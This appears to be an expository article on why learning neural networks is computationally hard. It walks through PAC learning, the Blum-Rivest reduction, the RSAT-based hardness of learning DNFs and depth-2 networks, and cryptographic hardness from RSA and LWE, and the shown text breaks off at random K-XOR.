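# The computational hardness of learning neural networks: the work of Daniely, Vardi and co-authors, and the case of random networks

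## What it means for a neural network to be hard to learn

The computational hardness of learning neural networks is a topic in computational learning theory, the study of which prediction rules an algorithm can find from examples in a reasonable amount of time. In the basic setting, an unknown neural network, called the target network, assigns a label to every input. An algorithm receives a set of labelled inputs and has to predict the labels of new ones. The algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially (like $n^2$ or $n^5$, not like $2^n$) in the number $n$ of input coordinates and the other parameters of the problem. Amit Daniely of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Gal Vardi and various co-authors have proved that, for many kinds of target network, no efficient algorithm can predict the new labels, provided that certain well-studied computational problems are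 as hard as they appear to be.

These theorems seem at odds with practice. Engineers successfully train networks with billions of weights by fairly simple methods, yet the negative results already apply to networks with a single hidden layer. In *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014) noted that the theory was mostly negative, while practitioners got good results from stochastic gradient descent and a few tricks, such as a different activation function or a network larger than the task requires. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, Daniely and Vardi (2020) examined whether the hardness comes from contrived weights that no real network has, and whether some generic property of ordinary weights makes learning easy. Whether such a property exists depends a good deal on what "learning" means, so the definitions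 need some care.

### The network and the task

A neuron takes a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers, forms a weighted sum plus a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function, called the activation, to the result. Older work mostly uses the threshold activation, which is 1 for positive sums and 0 otherwise. Recent work mostly uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max\{0,z\}$. On inputs made of bits, a pair of ReLU neurons can replace a threshold neuron with whole-number weights, because $\max\{0,z\}-\max\{0,z-1\}$ equals the threshold function for whole numbers $z$. Livni and colleagues use this to extend hardness results from threshold networks to ReLU networks.

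Depth means the number of layers of weights, so a depth-2 network has one hidden layer. Authors differ on whether the output neuron has an activation as well, and a theorem for one convention need not hold for the other. In Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, the output neuron has a ReLU unless the theorem states otherwise. The 2020 paper instead works with

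$$h_W(x)=\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{0,\langle w_i,x\rangle\}\Big]_{[0,1]},$$

where $w_i$ holds the weights of the $i$-th of $m$ hidden neurons and the outer bracket cuts off any value above 1. There are no biases and every weight in the second layer equals 1. Two more ReLU neurons can do the cutting off, which makes it a mild addition, but it is an addition.

Now the task. Fix a target network $f$ with values between 0 and 1 and a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over inputs. The algorithm receives pairs $(x,f(x))$, with each $x$ an independent draw from $\mathcal{D}$. Within polynomial time, and with probability at least 9/10, it must return a predictor $h$ with

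$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(h(x)-f(x))^2\big]\le \tfrac{1}{10}.$$

The left-hand side is the square loss. Always predicting 1/2 gives a loss of at most 1/4, so a loss of at most 1/10 is a modest requirement. A proof that no efficient algorithm can meet it also rules out efficient algorithms with a smaller loss.

This is a version of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In Valiant's original form, the labels are yes or no, the error of $h$ is the probability that it gets a fresh label wrong, and the learner must bring this error below any requested $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. As Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, the definition allows some error because very rare inputs may never appear in the sample, and some chance of failure because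 the sample as a whole may be unrepresentative. The predictor must also run in polynomial time. Otherwise, as Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, a learner could evade the time limit by returning the raw data with an instruction to do all the work at prediction time.

The difficulty in learning neural networks is computing time, not a shortage of data. For threshold networks, the number of examples that suffices grows roughly in proportion to the number of connections, and an algorithm with unlimited time could search for weights that fit them. Livni and colleagues recall that a threshold network of depth proportional to $T$ and size proportional to $T^2$ can calculate anything a computer can calculate in $T$ steps. Such networks therefore include the pseudorandom functions of cryptography, which cryptographers design so that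 no efficient algorithm can predict their values. This makes hardness unsurprising for large, deep networks, so the interesting theorems are about small ones.

### Which data, and how good a predictor

Realizable learning assumes that some function in the class under study fits every label exactly. Agnostic learning drops this assumption and requires the learner to come within $\varepsilon$ of the error of the best function in the class. For example, suppose each label is 1 exactly when an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset are 1. Each example then gives a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination recovers the subset. If one label in twenty is flipped, the equations contradict each other, and elimination no longer finds the rule, even though it still errs on only 5% of the examples. Realizable learning is a special case of agnostic learning, so a hardness proof for the realizable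 case also applies to the agnostic case.

Hardness depends just as much on the input distribution. A distribution-free learner must succeed on every distribution, while a distribution-specific learner need only succeed on one fixed in advance, such as uniformly random bits or a Gaussian. Suppose a threshold neuron outputs 1 on exactly one pattern of 20 bits. On uniformly random inputs it outputs 1 about once in a million times, so a predictor that always answers 0 is almost perfect. If half of all inputs equal the pattern, the same predictor is wrong half the time. This neuron is easy to learn in either case, since one positive example reveals the pattern. But proofs of distribution-free hardness rely on the same freedom to choose the distribution, and often put all the probability on a few carefully chosen inputs. A proof of hardness on a specific distribution doesn't have that freedom,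 so it is harder to find and more informative.

For yes-or-no labels, a weak learner need only beat a coin toss by some margin $\gamma$, that is, reach error $\frac12-\gamma$. A predictor that is right 51% of the time has $\gamma=0.01$. In the distribution-free setting, if accurate learning is hard, so is weak learning, because boosting can turn a weak learner into an accurate one. Boosting runs the weak learner repeatedly, each time on data reweighted towards the earlier mistakes, and combines the resulting predictors. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, conclude that for their hard problems no efficient algorithm reaches error $\frac12-n^{-c}$ for any constant $c$, so guessing is essentially the best efficient strategy. However, reweighting changes the input distribution, and a learner that works only on Gaussian inputs may fail on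 the reweighted ones. Hardness of weak learning on a specific distribution therefore needs its own proof.

### Proper and improper learners

A proper learner must return a member of the class it is learning, so a proper learner of three-neuron networks must return a three-neuron network. An improper learner may return any predictor that runs in polynomial time. Requiring a proper learner has little point for someone who only wants good predictions, and dropping the requirement can make a hard problem easy.

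The standard example is a logical formula with three terms, such as

$$(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee(x_3\wedge \bar{x}_4)\vee(x_5\wedge x_6),$$

where $\wedge$ is "and", $\vee$ is "or" and the bar is "not". Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved that no efficient algorithm can learn such formulas properly unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Almost all complexity theorists believe that they cannot. An improper learner goes around the obstacle, in a way that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets out in detail. Pick one literal (a variable or its negation) from each term and join the three with "or", as in $x_1\vee x_3\vee x_5$. The formula above gives eight such clauses, and it is true exactly when all eight are true. If some term holds, every clause contains a true literal. If all the terms fail,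 choosing a false literal from each produces a false clause.

This rewriting makes the search easy. The learner starts with every clause of three literals, of which there are at most $(2n)^3$, deletes each clause that is false on some positive example, and predicts with the conjunction of the remaining clauses. Every clause of the target is true on all positive examples and is therefore never deleted, so the final predictor fits all the data, including the negative examples. However, the learner needs more examples. There are $27^n$ ways to write a three-term formula and roughly $2^{8n^3}$ possible sets of clauses. The number of examples that guarantees good predictions grows with the logarithm of the number of possibilities, so it is of order $n$ for three-term formulas and of order $n^3$ for sets of clauses, both of which are polynomial.

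### Why fitting a tiny network is NP-complete

The gap between proper and improper learners also limits what we can conclude from the most famous hardness theorem about neural networks. In the late 1980s Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied a network with $n$ binary inputs, two hidden threshold neurons and one threshold neuron at the output. They proved that deciding whether any weights make this network reproduce all the labels in a given list of examples is NP-complete, which puts the problem among the hardest in NP. Earlier work by Stephen Judd had needed large and irregular networks, whereas this network is about as small as one with a hidden layer can be.

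Their proof starts from set splitting, a known NP-complete problem. Given some subsets of a finite set, one must decide whether the elements can be divided into two groups so that no subset falls wholly inside one group. Blum and Rivest turn each element into a point with a single 1 and a negative label, and each subset into a point with 1s at its members and a positive label. The origin is also labeled positive. With elements 1, 2, 3 and subsets {1,2} and {2,3}, the negative points are 100, 010 and 001, and the positive points are 000, 110 and 011. Dividing the elements into {1,3} and {2} solves the splitting problem and also gives the two hidden neurons. One cuts off the points with $-x_1+3x_2-x_3<-\frac12$, which are 100 and 001. The other cuts off the points with $3x_1-x_2+3x_3<-\frac12$, which is only 010. Neither neuron cuts off a positive point.

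Conversely, suitable weights give a valid split. Suppose one neuron cut off both 100 and 010 but not the origin. Then its weights for $x_1$ and $x_2$ would each be below a negative threshold, their sum would be even lower, and the neuron would also cut off 110, which is positive. So no subset can lie entirely within one group. Six extra points in three extra dimensions force the output neuron to combine the hidden neurons in the intended way. An algorithm that could decide whether suitable weights exist would therefore solve set splitting.

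The theorem applies only to a learner that must return a network of this shape. A learner free to return something else can sometimes avoid the hardness, as an example from Blum and Rivest shows. They replace the output neuron with an exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of the two hidden neurons fires, and report that fitting this network is also NP-complete if the inputs may take three values. But exactly one hidden neuron fires when the two weighted sums have opposite signs, which makes their product negative, and that product is a quadratic polynomial in the inputs. A single threshold neuron that receives the inputs and all their pairwise products can therefore fit any data the exclusive-or network can fit, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. If the output is an "and" instead, the network computes an intersection of two halfspaces (a halfspace is everything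 on one side of a plane), and in 2021 Daniely and Vardi wrote that no efficient distribution-free algorithm was known for that class. Fitting is NP-complete for both networks, even though an efficient method is known for the first when the learner may return a different kind of predictor.

### Why NP-hardness does not carry over

Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, explain why the usual NP-hardness argument works for proper learners but not improper ones. Suppose it is NP-hard to tell samples that some function in the class fits perfectly from samples on which every function in the class errs at least a quarter of the time. A proper learner must return a function in the class, so its error rate on the sample is low if a perfect fit exists and at least a quarter if not. Measuring that error rate would thus solve an NP-hard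 problem. An improper learner may return a predictor from outside the class that fits a sample no function in the class can fit, so a low error rate doesn't show that a perfect fit exists within the class.

A cleverer reduction might get around this, but there is evidence that the familiar kinds will not. In 2008 Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*, considered reductions that turn each instance of an NP-complete problem into a source of labelled examples that some small circuit fits if and only if the answer is yes. If such a reduction proved improper learning of circuits NP-hard, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that extends NP, would collapse to its second level, which few complexity theorists expect. If the reduction instead queried the learner over a constant number of rounds, it would give a way to convert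 any problem in NP that is hard on average into a one-way function, the basic ingredient of cryptography, and nobody knows how to do that. These results do not cover reductions with unlimited rounds.

In 2025, Blanc and colleagues got around this barrier, but only for learners given few examples. They built a class of functions that encode solutions to logical formulas and showed that no efficient learner, proper or improper, succeeds with only about $\log n$ examples unless randomised algorithms can solve NP problems efficiently. With about $n$ examples, learning is easy because the examples reveal most of the encoded solution. The hardness theorems for neural networks are stronger because they allow the learner any polynomial number of examples, and every known proof of such a theorem assumes more than the hardness of NP.

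These hardness results depend on the assumption that some problem is hard on typical instances, not just on the worst ones. Michael Kearns and Valiant were the first to use such problems from cryptography to show that simple classes are hard to learn even improperly. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt a random bit and so produce a labelled example, with the ciphertext as input and the bit as label. A learner that predicts the labels of new ciphertexts breaks the system, whatever form its predictor takes. So if small networks can carry out the decryption, they are hard to learn. Daniely and co-authors mostly start from random logical formulas or simple pseudorandom generators instead, which lets them prove hardness for much smaller networks.

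### Who moves first

Zhao points out that the hard input distribution in the cryptographic argument, which consists of ciphertexts, looks nothing like images or text. One can make the same objection to the weights, which are chosen to carry out a decryption. Theorists attribute such choices to an adversary. In the standard PAC definition, the adversary picks both the weights and the input distribution, and the learner must succeed on every combination.

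Other games are possible. In their 2020 paper, Daniely and Vardi draw the weights at random, for example as independent Gaussians, and the adversary then picks an input distribution that may depend on them. One could instead fix Gaussian inputs and let the adversary choose the weights, or let the adversary choose the weights and then add a little random noise to them. One could also have the adversary pick the input distribution before the weights are drawn at random, which differs from the 2020 game only in the order of the moves.

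The 20-bit detector suggests why it might matter whether the weights or the input distribution is chosen first. If the special pattern is chosen at random, an adversary who then picks the input distribution can make half of all inputs equal to the pattern. If the adversary must pick the distribution first, a fresh input matches the pattern with an average probability of one in $2^{20}$, whatever the distribution, and the predictor that always answers 0 is nearly perfect. The detector is too simple to be hard to learn in either order, but the difficulty of learning a network with a hidden layer may depend on who chooses the weights, who chooses the inputs, and who chooses first.

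## How a problem about random formulas becomes a learning problem

The usual NP-hardness argument fails for improper learners because they can sometimes fit a sample that no function in the class fits. In 2014 Daniely and colleagues instead used samples that no efficient learner can fit, whatever kind of predictor it returns. The labels in these samples are fair coin flips, independent of the inputs, so a predictor can match them only by storing them or by luck. By their theorem, if no efficient algorithm can tell such labels from labels produced by a function in the class, then no efficient algorithm can learn the class. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz connected this to a much-studied problem about random logical formulas and so derived a hardness result for networks with one small hidden layer.

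### Why coin flips defeat short predictors

Suppose that 10,000 bits are enough to describe any predictor that a certain learner can return. The learner then has at most $2^{10{,}000}$ possible predictors. Now take 1,000,000 inputs and toss a fair coin to label each one. A predictor fixed in advance will get about half of the labels wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent coin flips strays from its mean, gives for $m$ labels

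$$\Pr\big[\text{error}\le \tfrac12-t\big]\le e^{-2mt^2}.$$

With $m=10^6$ and $t=0.1$, the probability that this predictor has an error of 0.4 or less is at most $e^{-20{,}000}$.

A learner uses some of the labels to choose its predictor rather than fixing it in advance, but it still chooses one of $2^{10{,}000}\approx e^{6{,}931}$ predictors. The probability that at least one of them reaches an error of 0.4 is at most $e^{6{,}931}\cdot e^{-20{,}000}$, or about $e^{-13{,}000}$, so seeing the labels doesn't help the learner reach that error.

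The sample has to be large compared with the predictor's description. With only 10,000 labels, a predictor of about 10,000 bits could store them all and make no errors. Hoeffding's bound for one predictor would then be $e^{-200}$, which is too weak for a union bound over $e^{6{,}931}$ candidates.

An error of 0.4 is also the right target for the networks of the previous section, where the learner had to reach a square loss of at most 1/10. If the labels are 0 or 1 and we round each prediction to the nearer of the two, every prediction that rounds to the wrong label has a square loss of at least $(1/2)^2=1/4$. A learner with an average loss of at most 1/10 therefore gets at most 40% of the labels wrong.

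### The theorem and its proof

For a given class of functions, a sample is realizable if some function in the class fits all its labels, and scattered if its labels are independent fair coin flips. An algorithm tells the two apart if it answers "realizable" with probability at least 3/4 on every realizable sample, and "scattered" with probability at least 3/4 on all but a vanishing fraction of scattered samples. In this language the theorem of Daniely and colleagues is:

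> Suppose that for every power $d$, no efficient algorithm can tell realizable samples of $n^d$ examples from scattered ones. Then no efficient algorithm can learn the class, even improperly.

Whoever proves hardness may choose the input distribution of the scattered samples. The original definition of "scattered" is a little wider and allows any source of samples on which each fixed function has probability at most $2^{-p}$ of achieving error at most some constant $\beta$, where $p$ can be as large a power of $n$ as needed. Coin-flip labels satisfy this with $\beta=1/4$ and $p=m/8$.

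For the proof, suppose that an efficient learner exists. On inputs of $n$ bits, it uses polynomially many examples and random bits. Together these amount to at most $n^c$ bits for some constant $c$, and they determine the predictor it returns, so it can return at most $2^{n^c}$ different predictors. The following procedure uses the learner to tell realizable samples from scattered ones.

1. Take the given sample $S$, with $m=n^{c+1}$ examples.
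2. Run the learner with a target error of 1/4. Whenever it asks for an example, hand it a random member of $S$.
3. Measure the error of the resulting predictor on the whole of $S$. Answer "realizable" if it is at most 1/4, and "scattered" otherwise.

If $S$ is realizable, a random member of $S$ is a valid labelled example, drawn from the uniform distribution over the inputs in $S$, so the learner must succeed with probability at least 3/4. If $S$ is scattered, each possible predictor has error at most 1/4 with probability at most $2^{-m/8}$, and the probability that any of them does is at most $2^{\,n^c-n^{c+1}/8}$, which vanishes as $n$ grows. The procedure therefore efficiently distinguishes realizable samples from scattered ones, which contradicts the assumption.

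The proof relies on the learner being distribution-free, since it must cope with a distribution concentrated on the inputs of one particular sample.

The same calculation covers learners that do only slightly better than guessing. In *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, Daniely (2016) considers predictors described by $n^a$ bits and an error of $\frac12-n^{-c}$. With $n^{2a+2c}$ coin-flip labels, a single predictor achieves this error with probability at most $e^{-2n^{2a}}$, so the probability that any of the $2^{n^a}$ predictors achieves it is at most $2^{n^a}e^{-2n^{2a}}$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows. Daniely needs this version for a theorem about single neurons and imperfect labels.

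### Clauses as inputs, assignments as functions

To apply the theorem, we need a class whose labels are hard to tell from coin flips. Daniely and colleagues found such classes in constraint satisfaction problems, which ask for values of variables that meet a list of conditions. The best-known example is $K$-SAT, where each condition is a clause that joins $K$ literals with "or", such as $v_1\vee\bar v_2\vee v_3$ for $K=3$. A formula is a list of clauses, and it is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

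The problem of finding an assignment that satisfies a given formula becomes a learning problem if we treat the clauses as inputs and each assignment $\psi$ as a function $h_\psi$ that labels them. The label $h_\psi(C)$ is 1 if $\psi$ makes the clause $C$ true and 0 otherwise. For example, if $\psi$ makes $v_1$ and $v_3$ true and $v_2$ false, then $h_\psi$ gives $v_1\vee v_2$ the label 1 and $v_2\vee\bar v_3$ the label 0. A formula then becomes a sample in which every clause has the label 1. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some function $h_\psi$ fits this sample, and finding a satisfying assignment means finding such a function.

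A random formula, whose clauses are drawn independently and uniformly from all possible clauses, is almost never satisfiable once it has enough clauses. For $K=3$, a given assignment makes a random clause true with probability 7/8, and there are $2^n$ assignments to $n$ variables. The expected number of satisfying assignments for $m$ clauses is therefore $2^n(7/8)^m$, which falls below 1 when $m$ exceeds about $5.2n$. Yet nobody knows how to efficiently tell random formulas from satisfiable ones unless the number of clauses is quite large.

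### The RSAT assumption

In 2002 Uriel Feige conjectured that no efficient algorithm can tell satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from random ones with $Cn$ clauses, for any large constant $C$. This is too weak for the theorem above, which requires hardness for samples of every polynomial size. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz therefore let the length of the clauses grow with the number of clauses. Their assumption, which they call RSAT, is:

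> For every power $d$ there is a $K$ such that no efficient algorithm can tell satisfiable $K$-SAT formulas from random ones when both have $n$ variables and $n^d$ clauses.

As in the theorem, the algorithm must answer "satisfiable" with probability at least 3/4 on every satisfiable formula, and "random" with probability at least 3/4 on all but a vanishing fraction of random formulas. This is called refuting random formulas, because an answer of "random" is evidence that no satisfying assignment exists.

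$K$ has to grow with $d$ because an algorithm that works with $n^2$ clauses also works with $n^3$, since it can ignore the extra ones. Once a formula has about $n^K$ clauses, it almost surely contains some $K$ variables that occur together with every pattern of negations, and those $2^K$ clauses cannot all be satisfied. The best algorithms known to Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz needed only about $n^{K/2}$ clauses for $K\ge4$, so RSAT is plausible only if $K$ is at least roughly $2d$.

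### Turning clauses into coin flips

RSAT doesn't yet fit the theorem, because every label in the sample is 1, so a predictor that always answers 1 makes no errors whether the formula is satisfiable or random. The sample also needs inputs with the opposite label, and these must be consistent with the satisfying assignment if there is one. Nobody can pick out clauses that this assignment makes false without knowing it. Random clauses can't be given the opposite label either, because any assignment makes most of them true.

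Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz solve this by bundling clauses. They split the $n^d$ clauses into $n^{d-1}$ blocks of $n$ and pick from each block $q$ clauses that share no variables. If a block has too few such clauses, the procedure stops and answers "satisfiable", which is safe because a random formula almost never has such a block. Each set of $q$ clauses forms a bundle, which is true only if all its clauses are true.

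A coin is then tossed for each bundle. On heads, the bundle stays and gets the label 0. On tails, a new random bundle replaces it and gets the label 1. The label 1 now means "contains a false clause".

If the original formula was random, the old bundles and the fresh ones have the same distribution. The labels then depend only on the coin tosses and the sample is scattered. If some assignment $\psi$ satisfies the formula, it makes every old bundle true, so the label 0 is correct for all of them. It also makes a fresh bundle true, and the label 1 wrong, with probability only

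$$\big(1-2^{-K}\big)^q.$$

For $K=3$ and $q=200$, this probability is about $2.5\times10^{-12}$, so even with a million fresh bundles, $\psi$ almost certainly fits every label. With $q=10$, the probability is about 0.26, so about a quarter of the fresh bundles would have the wrong label.

This step determines how large the hard formulas must be. With $m$ bundles, $q\ge 2^{K+2}\log_2 m$ is enough to make all the labels correct with high probability. Since $m$ is a power of $n$, this bound is a constant times $\log n$ for any fixed $K$. But a learner that uses more bits requires a larger sample, and hence a larger $d$ and $K$, so no single constant works for all learners. Therefore $q$ has to grow at least slightly faster than $\log n$.

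### Writing the hidden assignment as a DNF

We still need to write the labelling function as a DNF (disjunctive normal form), an "or" of terms like the three-term formula in the previous section. The statement "some clause in the bundle is false" is already an "or" of $q$ conditions, so we only need to write "this clause is false" as a single term.

This requires a suitable encoding of the bundles as bits. A bundle has $Kq$ positions for literals, and there are $2n$ possible literals. For every position $j$ and every literal $\ell$, let the bit $b_{j,\ell}$ be 0 if position $j$ holds the literal $\ell$, and 1 otherwise. Take $K=2$ and the assignment from before, which makes $v_1$, $\bar v_2$ and $v_3$ true. A clause in positions 1 and 2 is false exactly when neither position holds one of these three literals, that is, when

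$$b_{1,v_1}\wedge b_{1,\bar v_2}\wedge b_{1,v_3}\wedge b_{2,v_1}\wedge b_{2,\bar v_2}\wedge b_{2,v_3}$$

is true. For the clause $\bar v_1\vee v_2$, the only bits equal to 0 are $b_{1,\bar v_1}$ and $b_{2,v_2}$. Neither occurs in the term, so the term is true and the clause is indeed false. For $v_1\vee v_2$, the bit $b_{1,v_1}$ is 0, which makes the term false.

The encoding is the same for all assignments, and anyone can compute it. Only the choice of bits in each term depends on $\psi$, so a learner that finds a good predictor has in effect extracted information about a hidden satisfying assignment. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz describe the encoding as an extra layer of computation that makes the target function simpler without giving the learner anything it could not have computed itself.

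Suppose that an efficient algorithm can learn DNFs with $q(n)$ terms, where $q(n)$ grows faster than $\log n$. We choose $d$ large enough that the number of samples grows faster than the number of bits the algorithm uses. Under RSAT, there is then a $K$ for which no efficient algorithm can refute random $K$-SAT formulas with $n^d$ clauses. Bundling and encoding turn satisfiable formulas into realizable samples and random formulas into scattered ones. The learner could tell these apart and so refute the random formulas, which contradicts RSAT. So under RSAT no efficient algorithm can learn DNFs with more than logarithmically many terms.

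The hardness here depends heavily on the input distribution, which the adversary chooses to match the target function. Each term requires all $Kn$ of its bits to be 1, so on uniformly random bits the DNF is almost always 0 and trivial to predict. The hard inputs have only $Kq$ zeros among $2Knq$ bits, and about half of these inputs are bundles that $\psi$ satisfies.

For any constant number of terms, there is an efficient improper algorithm much like the one in the three-term example. This leaves a gap between a constant number of terms and $\log n$. Daniely and colleagues had closed it in their 2014 paper, where they derived hardness for any number of terms that grows with $n$ from a much broader assumption, but Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer refuted that assumption a year later. In 2021, Daniely and Vardi recovered the result from an assumption about simple pseudorandom generators. Servedio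 reports that the fastest known algorithm for DNFs with polynomially many terms takes time of about $2^{n^{1/3}}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

Hardness assumptions about random formulas also limit how reliably one can choose labels that no small DNF fits. If the list of inputs is long enough, coin flips will almost certainly produce such labels. But under a stronger version of the random $K$-SAT assumption, Li, Ren and Zhong (2026) prove in *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* that no efficient algorithm can produce them with certainty, even if it may guess nondeterministically.

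### From DNFs to networks

A network with one hidden layer can compute any DNF, using one hidden neuron for each term. Take

$$(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee(\bar x_3\wedge x_4)$$

on inputs of 0s and 1s. The ReLU neuron $\max\{0,\,x_1+x_2-1\}$ is 1 if both $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1, and 0 otherwise. Likewise, $\max\{0,\,x_4-x_3\}$ is 1 only when $x_3=0$ and $x_4=1$. In general, a neuron for a term with $k$ literals adds up the literals, subtracts $k-1$ and applies the ReLU. The sum of the hidden neurons is the number of true terms, and cutting it off at 1 gives the value of the DNF.

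The activation at the output matters here. With the cut-off, the network computes the DNF itself. With a ReLU at the output it can compute the opposite,

$$\max\big\{0,\;1-\max\{0,x_1+x_2-1\}-\max\{0,x_4-x_3\}\big\},$$

which is 1 when both terms are false and 0 otherwise. This is just as hard to learn, because exchanging 0 and 1 in the labels turns one problem into the other. With no activation at the output, the network would return the number of true terms, and the argument would not apply directly. So RSAT implies that no efficient distribution-free algorithm can learn depth-2 ReLU networks with more than about $\log n$ hidden neurons, provided that the output neuron has a cut-off or a ReLU.

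The negation of a DNF formula is an intersection of halfspaces. A term with $k$ literals is false exactly when its literals sum to at most $k-1$, which is a linear condition on the input, and the DNF is false when all these conditions hold. Learning intersections of more than logarithmically many halfspaces is therefore also hard under RSAT. As Zhao notes, a single threshold gate can compute the AND of several threshold neurons, so these intersections are a special case of depth-2 threshold networks.

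In this proof's networks, every weight into the hidden layer is 0 or 1, and the pattern of 1s encodes a satisfying assignment. No one would expect a trained network to have such weights, and drawing weights from a Gaussian would not produce them.

### The older route through cryptography

Before 2014, nearly all hardness results for improper learning followed the decryption argument of Kearns and Valiant. Decryption can be so complicated that only a large or deep network can carry it out, so Kearns and Valiant moved part of the calculation into the input.

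Servedio explains the idea with a version of the RSA cryptosystem in which one encrypts a number by cubing it modulo a product of two secret primes. With the primes 5 and 11, the modulus is 55, and raising to the 27th power undoes the cubing. The number 2 becomes $2^3=8$, and decryption must calculate $8^{27}$ modulo 55. Squaring repeatedly gives $8^2=9$, $8^4=26$, $8^8=16$ and $8^{16}=36$ modulo 55. Because $27=16+8+2+1$, the answer is

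$$36\cdot16\cdot9\cdot8\equiv 2 \pmod{55}.$$

For large numbers, the repeated squaring seems to require a deep circuit, but anyone who has the ciphertext can do it without knowing the secret. If the input already contains all the resulting powers, decryption only has to multiply the right ones together, and the secret determines which ones. A circuit whose depth is logarithmic in the number of bits can do this. The encoding of bundles in the RSAT proof follows the same principle.

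In this way Kearns and Valiant proved that polynomial-size formulas, finite automata and constant-depth threshold networks are hard to learn, assuming that problems such as breaking RSA are hard. Proving the same for networks with only one hidden layer required a simpler decryption function.

Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov found one in 2009, in the lattice-based cryptosystems of Oded Regev. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, explains clearly how Regev's encryption produces labelled examples. The secret is a vector $s$, and the public key consists of vectors $a$ and the values $\langle a,s\rangle+e$ modulo some number, where $e$ is a small random error. In a toy version, the modulus is 101, the secret is the single number 7, and the key contains the pairs (20, 40) and (55, 83). Without errors, the second numbers would be $20\cdot7=140\equiv39$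 and $55\cdot7=385\equiv82$, so both errors are 1. To encrypt a bit, the sender adds up a random selection of the pairs and, if the bit is 1, adds 50 to the second number of the sum. Using both pairs to encrypt a 1 gives $(75,\,173)\equiv(75,\,72)$. The owner of the secret calculates $72-7\cdot75=-453$, which is 52 modulo 101. This is much closer to 50 than to 0, so the bit is 1.

To decrypt, one thus calculates a linear function $z$ of the ciphertext and checks whether it lies near a multiple of the modulus or about halfway between two multiples. The bit is 0 exactly when $z$ lies outside all of the polynomially many intervals around the halfway points. Lying outside the interval from $a$ to $b$ means that $(z-a)(z-b)\ge0$, which is a quadratic condition on the ciphertext. If the input also contains all pairwise products of its coordinates, each of these conditions defines a halfspace.

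Klivans and Sherstov concluded that, if it is hard to approximate the shortest vector in certain lattices, no efficient algorithm can learn intersections of $n^c$ halfspaces for any constant $c>0$. The result also applies to depth-2 threshold networks with $n^c$ hidden neurons. Assuming RSAT instead lowers the number of halfspaces or neurons to just over $\log n$, but RSAT is a newer assumption, and no widely used cryptosystem relies on it.

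In both routes, a learner would distinguish realizable samples from scattered ones. To see this for Regev's cryptosystem, suppose we replace the public key with uniformly random numbers. Under the learning with errors (LWE) assumption, no efficient algorithm can detect the change. With the true key, the labels are realizable by decryption. But Vardi explains that ciphertexts made with the fake key carry almost no information about the encrypted bits, so their labels are practically coin flips.

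A cryptosystem has to use the same kind of keys and ciphertexts against every efficient attacker and withstand them all. Daniely and colleagues point out that hardness of learning requires less, because one can look at the learner first and then construct a problem that it fails to learn. The RSAT proof does this by choosing $d$ and $K$ after counting the learner's bits.

Recent work has made the cryptographic approach more competitive. In 2024, Stefan Tiegel proved that learning intersections of slightly more than $\log\log n$ halfspaces is hard when the inputs are real numbers, under a stronger lattice assumption than Klivans and Sherstov used. In November 2026, Vardi extended the method to functions that depend on very few of their input bits. The proof cuts the ciphertext vector into blocks and lists, for each block, its inner product with every possible block of the secret. Decryption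 then uses only the entry in each list that matches the secret. If no algorithm can solve LWE in dimension $n$ in time $2^{o(n)}$, then no efficient algorithm can learn functions that depend on only $\log N$ of $N$ input bits.

Any such function is a DNF with at most $N$ terms, each with at most $\log N$ literals. To Vardi's knowledge, this is the first proof from LWE or lattice problems that DNFs of polynomial size are hard to learn improperly. It also gives hardness for depth-2 networks with up to $N$ hidden neurons and, again, a cut-off or ReLU at the output. The hidden neurons in these networks depend only on the same $\log N$ inputs. Under RSAT, hardness holds with far fewer hidden neurons, but each must depend on a large share of the input. The LWE result is close to the best possible, since trying every set of $\log N$ inputs takes time $N^{O(\log N)}$ and the result rules out any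 algorithm that takes time $N^{o(\log N/(\log\log N)^2)}$.

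## Why a single neuron is hard to learn from imperfect labels

The previous section covered networks with a hidden layer and correctly labeled examples. With correct labels, a single threshold neuron, or halfspace, is easy to learn. Each example $(x,y)$ with $y=\pm1$ gives a linear inequality for the weights, and linear programming finds weights that satisfy all the inequalities in polynomial time. If some labels are wrong, the inequalities may contradict each other. Learning in this setting is called agnostic, and opt denotes the lowest error of any halfspace.

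In 2016 Daniely proved that an efficient learner may be unable to do noticeably better than guessing even when some halfspace is right on 99.9% of the examples. The proof assumes that a problem about random XOR formulas is hard. More precisely, even if opt is guaranteed to be at most $\eta$, for an arbitrarily small constant $\eta>0$, no efficient distribution-free algorithm reaches an error of $\frac12-n^{-c}$ for any constant $c$. This holds even if the inputs are made of bits and the learner may return any kind of predictor.

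### The random K-XOR assumption

If 1 stands for true and −1 for false, negating a variable changes its sign. Each constraint in a $K$-XOR formula requires the product of $K$ literals with different variables to be 1, as in $v_1\cdot(-v_4)\cdot v_7=1$ for $K=3$. A fixed assignment satisfies about half the constraints of a random formula, and if the formula is long enough, no assignment satisfies much more than half.

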